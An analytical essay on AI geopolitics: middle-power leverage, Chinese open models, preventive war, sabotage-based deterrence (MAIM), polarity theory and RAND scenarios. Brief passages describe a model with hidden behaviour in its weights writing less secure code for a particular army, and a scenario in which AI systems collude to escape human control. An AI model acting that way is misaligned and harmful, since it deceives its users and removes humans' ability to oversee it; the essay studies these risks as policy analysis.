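Supply-chain leverage costs less than a frontier laboratory because some countries already have it. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that TSMC and other chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that other liberal democracies, which the United States needs to beat China, should help it in return for assured, continued access to frontier AI and new military technology.

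The essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested whether this kind of leverage works in practice. It cites the negotiation between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 over sales of ASML's older lithography machines, after which the Dutch restricted sales to China, as Washington had pressed them to do. The episode shows that a chokepoint can hurt the customer, but it is poor evidence that the Netherlands could use one against the United States. ASML builds light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so each country could stop the other's production.

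Washington can also act on its threat faster than the Netherlands can. It can withdraw a model in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped delivering machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had, and American laboratories might not run short of chips for a year or two. Refusing to service installed machines would do damage sooner, but to Taiwan first. This kind of leverage could therefore deter a long exclusion from frontier AI better than it could prevent a three-week cutoff during a crisis. It would be more useful if several countries held it jointly, which is the strongest practical reason to combine Winter-Levy's advice with Brookings's.

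In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) criticizes a different form of leverage, Leicht's proposal that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with the models of American laboratories. Caffarra expects this to deepen American control, because Europe would be handing over the one thing it has that the laboratories lack. The danger is greater for data, which a factory cannot take back once it has shared it, than for goods such as spare parts, which a supplier can stop delivering at any time.

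### Borrowing from China

Chinese open-weight models offer states the quickest way out of dependence on Washington, because they are good, cheap and cannot be withdrawn once downloaded. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) finds that African developers choose models for their affordability, access and agency, while American policy concentrates on reaching the frontier first.

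American companies also use Chinese AI models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

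A model downloaded onto a ministry's own servers cannot receive orders from Beijing or send data there unless someone connects it to a network that allows this. Behaviour hidden in the weights is a harder problem. For example, a model could write slightly less secure code when it works for a particular army, and testers might not notice. An American model could also have hidden behaviour, but its supplier would have more to lose among US allies if testers found it.

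China may also become a less dependable source. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already released as open source or published in papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licences. The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of technologies on the proposed list have to register in advance until the ministry issues the final list.

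The Chinese draft and the American order restrict almost opposite things. The American order in June stopped foreigners from using models over the internet. The Chinese draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign ministry that wants its own copy of a model because it does not trust anyone's internet service would therefore be more exposed to the Chinese rules than a student using a chatbot.

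Beijing could still hold back a new model, because even the simplified process requires a licence. Copies already abroad would keep working but would become outdated. A country whose best open model was three months behind the frontier when releases stopped would be fifteen months behind a year later if it had no other source. Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the frontier in December, would limit that gap. The House chairs want more American open models because of the rivalry with China, but those models would also give middle powers a second source that neither government could recall.

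### When the host state depends on the developer

A state can also lose access to AI from a developer it hosts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept contracts that allowed use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. As Kahn explains, the designation required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work.

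In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

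The majority's reasoning is close to Philippe's complaint about infrastructure that others can unplug. Whoever trains and updates a model can change what it will do, and an army that has planned around the model can do little to prevent this. When a foreign army uses an American model, both the company and the American government can interfere with it.

Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier laboratories are indispensable partners for states because they have the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into those models' strengths and weaknesses. Governments cannot compel a company's engineers to build a weapon well, even though they can use an export order to stop the company from serving customers.

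Unlike its allies, the United States could turn to other suppliers, and Wingrove and Metz report that the Pentagon was doing so. Having several developers at home thus protected the United States against a refusal by one of them, but it did not protect foreigners against the US government. A single national project would prevent such a contract dispute because the government would control the project, but it would leave the government without an alternative if the project's staff refused or its models failed. The dispute also gives allies some encouragement, because it shows that American courts and companies can resist the executive. Washington's control is therefore less complete than the June order made it look, although resistance in court takes months.

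### Coercion against weakness

A country that replaces a good foreign model with a worse one of its own may be less safe. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that attackers will have AI nearly as good as the best, through theft, jailbreaks or open models, whatever a middle power decides to use. If its defenders use weaker AI than the attackers do, they will be at a disadvantage.

Suppose one country buys the best American model and keeps an open model, six months behind, ready on its own computers, while another relies on a national model that trails the frontier by a year. If Washington cuts off the first country, it falls six months behind, but the second is always a year behind, even when nobody threatens it. The first country is therefore better protected against attackers even after a cut-off, provided that its backup works and its staff have practised using it.

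The comparison understates the danger of coercion, because a cut-off would probably come during a quarrel with the United States, when the country most needed its defences. Denmark has had to think about this since Trump demanded Greenland. A threat can also succeed without being carried out. A government that expects to lose six months of capability in the middle of a crisis may give way on the original dispute. The backup reduces what Washington can gain by the threat, but cannot eliminate it while the American model is clearly better.

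A state that builds its own AI can harm other countries as well. If a national laboratory guards its model weights badly, spies may steal them. The theft adds to proliferation only if the stolen model is better than those the thief could download for free, so a laboratory a year behind the frontier has little worth stealing. The state might still run badly tested systems in its power grid or air defences, where a failure would mainly harm its own population and perhaps a neighbour's.

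When a state stops relying on foreign AI, its supplier loses a power that is not always harmful. A supplier could withdraw a model to stop a customer from using it in a war of aggression, much as arms exporters withhold ammunition and spare parts. Whether the world is worse off without this power depends on how the supplier would have used it. In June, Washington used it against allies over flaws that a Chinese model could also find.

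A middle-power coalition that spent $500 billion and caught up would escape American coercion. But its model weights would be worth stealing, and its laboratory would be close enough to the frontier to push OpenAI and Anthropic to move faster. A cheaper programme, built around open models running on a country's own hardware, avoids both dangers but leaves Washington with some of its leverage. How much remains depends on how much more valuable frontier models are than open ones, which no middle power controls.

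## Whether a large lead prevents war or provokes it

A country that loses access to American AI can use an open model instead, but an open model would not protect it if the owner of the best AI tried to conquer it. Leaders who expect to be conquered may consider attacking the leading project before it succeeds.

People who want a large lead hope it would prevent war. They think a rival with no chance of winning would have no reason to fight, so it would accept the kind of deal that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China. That might be true once the lead is decisive. But before then, perhaps for months or years, rivals could see a decisive lead coming and still be able to stop it.

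A state can also start a war it is likely to lose. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, gives the example of Japan in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Japan attacked in 1941 out of strategic desperation. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin, nor did it provoke an attack on the American programme. But the early arsenal was too small to be decisive, so this is a weak test of what a much larger lead would do.

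### Why a promise may not be enough

International relations theorists call the danger of such a war a commitment problem. Suppose two states share something worth 100. If they fought now, the war would destroy 20, and each could expect to end up with 40. In two years, one of them will have a decisive strategic advantage and could leave the other with 5. That state offers a permanent even split. Both would prefer 50 to fighting, but in two years the stronger state could break its promise at no risk, and it cannot prove today that it won't. The other state therefore compares 40 from fighting now with 5 from waiting, and attacks. Neither state has misunderstood the other, so better information would not have prevented the war.

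A slower change is less dangerous. If the weaker state's prospects fell from 40 to 5 over ten years, it would lose only 3.5 a year, and its rival could offset each year's decline with a concession smaller than the losses from a war. An intelligence explosion might leave no time for such concessions.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model the problem when the rival is unsure what the leading state wants. Their worst case is "trampling", in which the leading state uses its AI to threaten the rival's survival. Say that a preventive war costs the rival *c*, that trampling would cost it *V*, and that it puts the chance of being trampled at *P*. It then does better to attack if *PV* is greater than *c*. In the game an attack always stops the project. If it works only with probability *s*, the rival attacks when

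*sPV* > *c*.

If trampling is ten times as bad as war and an attack is sure to work, the rival attacks when *P* is above 10 percent. Patell and Guest point out that *P* is the product of three probabilities: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that this state will get it, and that it would use it to trample others. If these are 50, 60 and 40 percent, *P* is 12 percent and the rival attacks. If the last fell to 30 percent, *P* would be 9 percent and the rival would wait. The leading state can therefore prevent an attack without reassuring its rival completely.

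A war between nuclear powers could be almost as bad as being trampled, so a rival would have to be nearly certain of the danger before starting one. It would lose much less by trying secret sabotage. If that loss were a thousandth of *V* and the sabotage had a 5 percent chance of stopping the project, it would be worth trying whenever *P* was above 2 percent. Rivals are therefore much more likely to try sabotage than to start a war deliberately, although the sabotage could lead to one.

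### How likely an attack is

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would cause a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either power might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Because Taiwan makes so many of the chips used for AI, the race to develop it also makes the dispute over the island more dangerous.

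Mueller adds that China might not want to stop the American project. Its leaders could let the United States do the expensive work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI that a private company had built. The leading state has its own temptation to attack rivals in order to keep its monopoly.

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in racing to superintelligence: war, the United States losing the race, and humanity losing control of the winner's AI. Reducing one risk can increase another. Hurrying makes the United States less likely to lose the race, but it leaves less time for safety work and gives the rival more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, so hurrying might start the race that the United States fears. The risk of losing control could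 also draw more countries into a conflict, because an AI that escaped its makers' control would threaten their allies as well as their enemies.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to sabotage into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so the United States and China would deter each other.

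The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. Its hackers, or insiders it had bribed, might then secretly spoil training runs. If the project continued, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of the rival's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, however, both China and the United States have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

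For MAIM to work, each state has to know roughly where its rival's large data centres are and whether AI systems there are designing their own successors. It also has to be able to damage those data centres, and the rival has to know that it can. Hendrycks and Khoja think these conditions mostly hold today. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

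### What the critics say, and how Hendrycks and Khoja answer

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a government loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If a project has a 30 percent chance of surviving sabotage, a government that continues it wins 30 percent of the time and otherwise ends up with no project, just as if it had stopped.

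Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful against a government determined to race. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Most of these benefits come from slowing the project rather than persuading a government not to start it. Deterrence in the usual sense would need a punishment beyond the loss of the project, which would make escalation more likely.

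Other critics object that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit. They also think a somewhat vague red line can still deter, since nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it. But the automation of research would be harder to see than a power station failing under attack, because a laboratory can automate one task at a time, and outsiders might disagree for months about whether it had crossed the line.

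Hidden or dispersed computing is a harder problem. *Against racing to AGI* points out that sabotaging large projects would not stop progress in algorithms and hardware. As the same abilities required less computing power, a state could split its work among smaller sites or hide it among ordinary commercial data centres. If it also protected its projects well against hackers and spies, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

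Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce it through talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even without MAIM. But they also want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage, which could make mistaken attacks more common unless the talks and inspections came first.

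MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable, which conflicts with other safety advice. Measures that stop China from stealing a model also make it harder for China to sabotage the model, so a well-guarded American project could look like a bid for dominance. With the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, an attack on the American AI industry would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience lowers *s* in the formula, but MAIM depends on *s* staying high.

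Merging the American laboratories would make MAIM easier to operate, because China would have one main project to watch and disable. It would also give China a stronger reason to disable that project. Several large companies would be harder to stop than a single project, and Mueller counts the size and variety of the American industry as protection against attack.

### Five powers in place of two

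If the number of AI powers grows from two to five, each project has four rivals that might sabotage it instead of one, and the number of attacker-target pairs rises from two to 20. If each pair had an independent 2 percent chance a year of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 33 percent. It would be much lower if allies left each other's projects alone.

A bid for dominance would be less likely to succeed, because any of several states could sabotage it. But each might wait for another to take the risk, as allies often do when they face a common enemy. If the five states were closely matched, no single breakthrough would put one as far ahead, but the lead might change hands more often and frighten a different set of rivals each time.

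With more rivals, a state whose training run fails would find it harder to know whom to blame. It has a fair idea when there are only two suspects. With five, it might retaliate against the wrong country, and a weaker power could attack in the hope that two stronger ones would blame each other. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage stops the project no matter who carried it out. That is true of the sabotage itself, but the victim's response depends heavily on whom it blames.

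States that don't build frontier AI might still attack those that do. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If only one or two countries had frontier AI, the other nuclear powers would have more to fear and would still have their weapons. A multipolar world may be safer in this respect, provided that the states with the most destructive weapons keep up in AI. Spreading frontier AI to Canada and France but not to Russia, for example, would do little to reassure Russia.

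### Whether nuclear weapons still protect their owners

Much of this fear depends on the idea that AI could let a state defeat a nuclear power without suffering a nuclear attack itself. Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this is very unlikely. The attacker would need to destroy all the other side's weapons first or stop almost all of them in flight.

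A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them at nearly the same time. Nobody could rehearse this under realistic conditions. Suppose a country has 200 weapons it could use to retaliate, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.995 percent chance against each.

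The defender can make the task harder still by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and moving its forces at random. Fearon points out that no intelligence can predict a private coin toss it has no information about. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could send nuclear weapons by sea or smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

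If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would give the leading state limited power over a nuclear rival. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive.

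Fearon does allow for smaller changes, such as better targeting that might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If AI made a first strike somewhat more promising, the other side would add weapons and change how it deployed them, which brings its own dangers. Because those countermeasures take time, the argument is strongest if AI improves over many years, and weaker if one state becomes much more capable before its rivals can react.

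Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to imagine what a superintelligence could do, much as gorillas could not foresee how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not show how AI would find every submarine. Fearon anticipates such arguments. He argues that if AI can have any power that physics allows, nobody can plan for it, and a government with such power would be too dangerous for even its own citizens to trust, so he sees little sense in racing to get it first.

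Fearon is more worried about small groups. AI might help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread propaganda that leaves people trusting nobody. States usually have reasons not to use biological weapons, including fear of retaliation and of infecting their own people. But Fearon considers it obvious that if everyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

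If no lead lets a state conquer a nuclear power, a state has less reason to seek a large lead, and its rivals have less reason to sabotage it. But if terrorists are the greater danger, governments should care a lot about how many developers can give the public dangerous abilities. Fearon expects the United States and China to share an interest in limiting the spread of these abilities, although control would be hard because the same research has so many peaceful uses.

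### Belief and uncertainty

Mueller accepts that a disarming first strike may be a fantasy, but stresses that leaders act on what they believe. In the formula, *P* is the rival's own estimate, so a mistaken estimate can start a war as easily as a correct one. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. The US government would find this difficult, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes.

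Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups, each of which changes one of the other terms in the formula. A state can protect its projects, which lowers *s*; threaten to retaliate, which raises *c*; or reassure its rival, which lowers *P*. Protection costs money and may slow research. Threats work poorly against sabotage that an attacker expects to keep secret. Reassurance can conflict with both, since showing a rival how the projects work also shows it where to strike. A few measures don't have these drawbacks, and Mueller singles out better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

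He is fairly hopeful overall. Wars between states are rare, and leaders seldom take large risks knowingly, so he sees no clear reason for deterrence to fail over AI in particular. He worries most about limited attacks that seem to take few resources and be easy to hide.

Sarah Kreps most fears the uncertain period before the breakthrough, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If governments could see test results and the size of training runs, they would be less likely to assume the worst. AI might then help them predict how the other side would see a blockade or sanctions. Kreps concedes that a state might keep its progress secret while its rival was open, and that leaders might trust a wrong prediction.

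She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks long given the progress of 2026. A shorter wait would leave less time for misunderstandings but shift power faster. Openness also solves only part of the problem. In the example of the two states sharing 100, the weaker one attacked because both knew exactly what was coming. Some uncertainty can even help, because a government that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest count on such doubts to make reassurance feasible.

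### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why promises by the United States might fail. First, a penalty that would deter the country today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely wants peace will leave office, and even the same president might become more ambitious when domination looked easy.

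Most diplomatic signals work because they require a sacrifice that only a sincere government would make, but a sacrifice alone does not show that a leading state is peaceful. An aggressive government also wants to avoid a preventive war, and has even more to gain by waiting, so it would make the same sacrifice and attack later. A signal is therefore useful mainly if it changes what the leading state can do later, or what it would gain by doing it.

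| Type of commitment | Example | What an aggressive leading state would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost paid now | Spending money to show good faith | Pay, wait and attack later |
| Cost paid regularly | Continuing to fund a joint programme | Pay, wait and attack later |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Attack if the gain exceeds the penalty |
| Deposit it would forfeit | Computer chips held abroad | Attack if the gain exceeds the deposit |
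| Loss of the ability to attack | Weapons that cannot strike first | Hold back, if the restriction really works |

If domination were worth 100, a penalty would have to exceed 100 to make an attack a loss. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish the United States once it had a decisive advantage.

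Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures that could start soon. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a non-nuclear one. It could also close gaps in the covert action rules that let a president delay telling the full intelligence committees, sometimes for a very long time. Such laws are more credible than a speech because they outlast a president and give more people a chance to object. They might lower a rival's estimate of *P* from 12 percent to 9 percent, though they would not make an attack impossible.

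Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, which would give rivals a strong guarantee if it worked. But anyone with the weights could often undo this training, as with open models, and a system that still had it might help design a successor that would assist in such violations. Rivals would need proof that no altered or secret system existed, which current verification methods cannot provide.

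"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The restriction would have to cover most of the American arsenal, and it would have to be impossible for either side to make the weapons register a false attack or miss a real one. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace, since a missile's location is easier to detect than who started a war. But a missile with that limit could not retaliate either, so a nuclear power could not accept it for the forces it relies on for deterrence.

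Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this research is a fairly weak signal of peaceful intentions, since an aggressive state would also want its rival to keep control of a superintelligence. But it would be worth doing even if it reassured nobody, because it makes a disaster in any country less likely.

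Of the proposals in the table, the deposit changes incentives most directly without disarming anyone. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Because it could use the chips where they were in peacetime, it would never need to withdraw them, as it would a deposit of money. It might try to capture them at the start of a war, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The deposit would also have to grow as chips became cheaper and the American economy expanded.

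Such a scheme needs a host that both sides trust, so a middle power could help prevent war even without a frontier laboratory of its own. But a close American ally might hesitate to destroy the chips, and Washington might be reluctant to let a country that China trusted host them.

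## How strategic stability is assessed with one, two or many AI powers

Nobody knows whether a host country would destroy American chips to punish an attack, because no government has tried such a scheme. Most questions about AI and war also lack precedent, so analysts rely on theories about earlier great powers, the history of nuclear weapons, scenarios and war games. These methods can show how a war might start, but they are much worse at showing how likely that is.

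### Counting the great powers

International relations theorists call the number of great powers in the world its polarity. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is the most stable. Each superpower knew that the other was its main threat, so it watched the whole world and responded to small changes before they grew. Both were also strong enough to lose an ally without upsetting the balance. In a world of several powers, security depends on allies who may change sides, and each state can hope that another will confront an aggressor. Waltz later conceded that two superpowers tend to overreact to each other, but he thought the miscalculations of several powers were worse.

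Karl Deutsch and David Singer reached the opposite conclusion the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They argued that with more powers, two states that quarrel over one issue are more likely to need each other's help on another. They also argued that a quarrel can grow into a war only if it takes up a certain share of a government's limited attention, and that having more rivals leaves less attention for each. They did not expect these effects to make an uncontrolled spread of nuclear weapons safe.

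If all *n* powers are rivals, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rivals. A power that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives each one 1/(*n* − 1) of it. The table shows how the total danger of war changes with *n*, with the danger between two powers set at 1.

| Powers | Rivalrous pairs | Attention to each rival | Total danger if one side's attention is enough | Total danger if it takes both sides' attention |
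|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 11% | 5 | 0.56 |

If the danger between two powers doesn't depend on how much attention they pay each other, the total danger is proportional to the number of pairs, so ten powers are 45 times as dangerous as two. If one government can start a war alone, each pair's danger falls in proportion to the attention that government pays the other, but the total still rises as powers are added. Five powers are safer than two only if both governments must keep a quarrel going, so that the danger depends on the product of their shares of attention. Even then, ten powers are only slightly safer than five.

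Waltz would add that attention also prevents wars. In July 1914 the British cabinet was preoccupied with Ireland, and German leaders misjudged whether Britain would fight. AI could weaken both arguments. A government whose AI reads every intercepted message and satellite image could watch nine rivals about as closely as one, although its leaders' time would still be limited. The count of pairs also assumes that everyone is a rival. If three of the five powers were firm allies, there would be seven pairs of rivals instead of ten.

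Theorists also disagree about whether a world with a single great power is stable. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any likely coalition to match, so nobody would fight the United States for leadership and other states had less reason to compete with each other. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that a dominant power that tries to manage the world ends up fighting weak states that resist it, and that if it withdraws, other states fight among themselves. In his view, the weak states also have a strong reason to acquire nuclear weapons.

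Both arguments could be true of a single leader in AI. It might fight no wars with other great powers but many with small ones, especially if machines did most of its fighting and few of its own soldiers died. Wohlforth's argument also starts from an existing lead, so it offers little guidance on the dangerous period before the lead is secure.

History cannot settle the dispute, because the modern world has had only one bipolar period and one unipolar one. Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time as bipolarity, so the lack of a war between the superpowers may be due to the weapons, the number of powers or both. Europe was multipolar during its long stretches of peace in the nineteenth century and also when both world wars began.

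Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play the powers to try to make up for the shortage of cases. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the others hold back and worst by holding back while another attacks. Mutual restraint is better for everyone than mutual attack. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 80 games of each version. War broke out in 65 percent of the two-player games and 81.3 percent of the three-player games. The two-player rate fell to 42.5 percent when the players could send public messages.

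Much of the increase comes from having a third player who might attack. If each player attacked independently with the same probability, adding a third would raise the rate from 65 percent to about 79 percent. But both players attacked at once in about half of the two-player wars, far more often than independent choices would produce, so a third player with the same habits would raise the rate to 76 percent at most. The remaining five points could be chance in a sample of 80 games, although the models' written reasons did shift towards preemption and vulnerability with three players. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave the same way.

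### More may be better, or worse

Waltz preferred a world with two great powers but more than two nuclear powers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that nuclear weapons make the destruction a war would cause so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. He thought a country could deter an enemy with a larger arsenal if it had a small force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than either a rapid spread or no spread.

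Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, answered that organisations control nuclear weapons and are less rational than the states in Waltz's theory. Officers tend to favour preventive war, military routines can leave weapons exposed to a first strike, and complicated systems have accidents. Sagan had found, for example, that the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California during the Cuban missile crisis because the test was on the schedule, even though it had already put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

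Events since then have not settled the debate between Waltz and Sagan. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in Kargil in 1999. Waltz's supporters can cite the war's small scale as evidence for his view, while Sagan's supporters can point out that two nuclear-armed states still went to war.

Waltz's argument does not transfer easily to AI. A hundred warheads that would survive an attack can deter an enemy with thousands, but an AI system's value for cyber defence depends heavily on how it compares with the attacker's. Nuclear powers may well keep their protection whatever happens in AI, as Fearon argues, but a country doesn't gain that protection by training a frontier model. Nor could anyone guarantee the slow spread that Waltz wanted, because a thief can copy a model's weights in hours and a company can publish them in an afternoon, whereas a new nuclear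 state needs years to produce uranium or plutonium.

AI progress is also harder to observe than nuclear weapons development. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether it is running AI models for customers or using them to design more advanced ones. Deterrence works badly when rivals don't know each other's capabilities. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on states detecting a rival's project early enough to sabotage it.

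Private companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments own all nuclear warheads. Companies have customers, investors and release dates, and few have any experience of managing a military crisis. Sagan's argument therefore applies to AI better than Waltz's, because it depends more on how organisations behave than on what the weapon can do. Armies that rush AI into service have the same weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions.

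A more basic limit of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. For this reason, scholars in the research that Hatz reviews tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, although states can race to build military AI. The number of AI developers a country wants might also depend on the use, with many more wanted for hospitals and factories than now and many fewer for missiles.

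### Eight futures from RAND

Scenario studies do not need a close historical parallel. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (July 2025), describes eight futures. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. Interviewees often named the degree of centralisation as an important influence on the outcome, and it became one of the report's two axes. The other axis is who gains power.

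| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s is a hopeful scenario of centralised development. American companies build AGI while working very closely with their government. AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control and limits the technology's spread. Other countries get AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. By then the American economy and armed forces have pulled ahead, and the US government decides who may have access.

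The Wild Frontier is a decentralised and much darker scenario. AGI becomes cheap to build, export controls fail, and powerful models spread through theft or open release. States, companies and criminals all run their own systems, and the least cautious train superintelligence. Some systems malfunction and damage infrastructure. Governments face so many crises at once that they lose power to smaller groups.

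These two stories differ in much more than the number of developers, even though they seem to favour concentration. The New '90s assumes that the government finds a safe way to deploy AGI. In The AGI Coup, a few companies also dominate, but they hurry, and their systems work together to escape human control. Mushroom Cloud Computing begins, like The New '90s, with a growing American lead, but China decides that it must act before the gap becomes permanent, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. An American lead can thus result in a decade of dominance or a war, depending on assumptions that Pavel and colleagues chose in advance. Comparing the scenarios helps to identify which assumptions matter without establishing which are true.

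The report also measures success by American power. Cold War 2 leaves the United States and China roughly equal, and the report classes this as a gain for America's adversaries. There is good reason to worry about this balance, because the two countries' drones and cyber weapons could start a war by accident. But a government in India or Brazil might prefer it to The New '90s. Comparing the scenarios for global security requires judging each one again by its risk of war and disaster.

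Pavel and colleagues say they looked for extreme outcomes rather than likely ones, and they do not claim that their eight scenarios cover every possibility. They acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may give too much weight to technology and repeat the experts' blind spots. They also note that the two axes affect each other, since a government that fears losing may centralise development.

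Every short list of scenarios leaves out a great deal. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. Even with only two possible values for each uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations.

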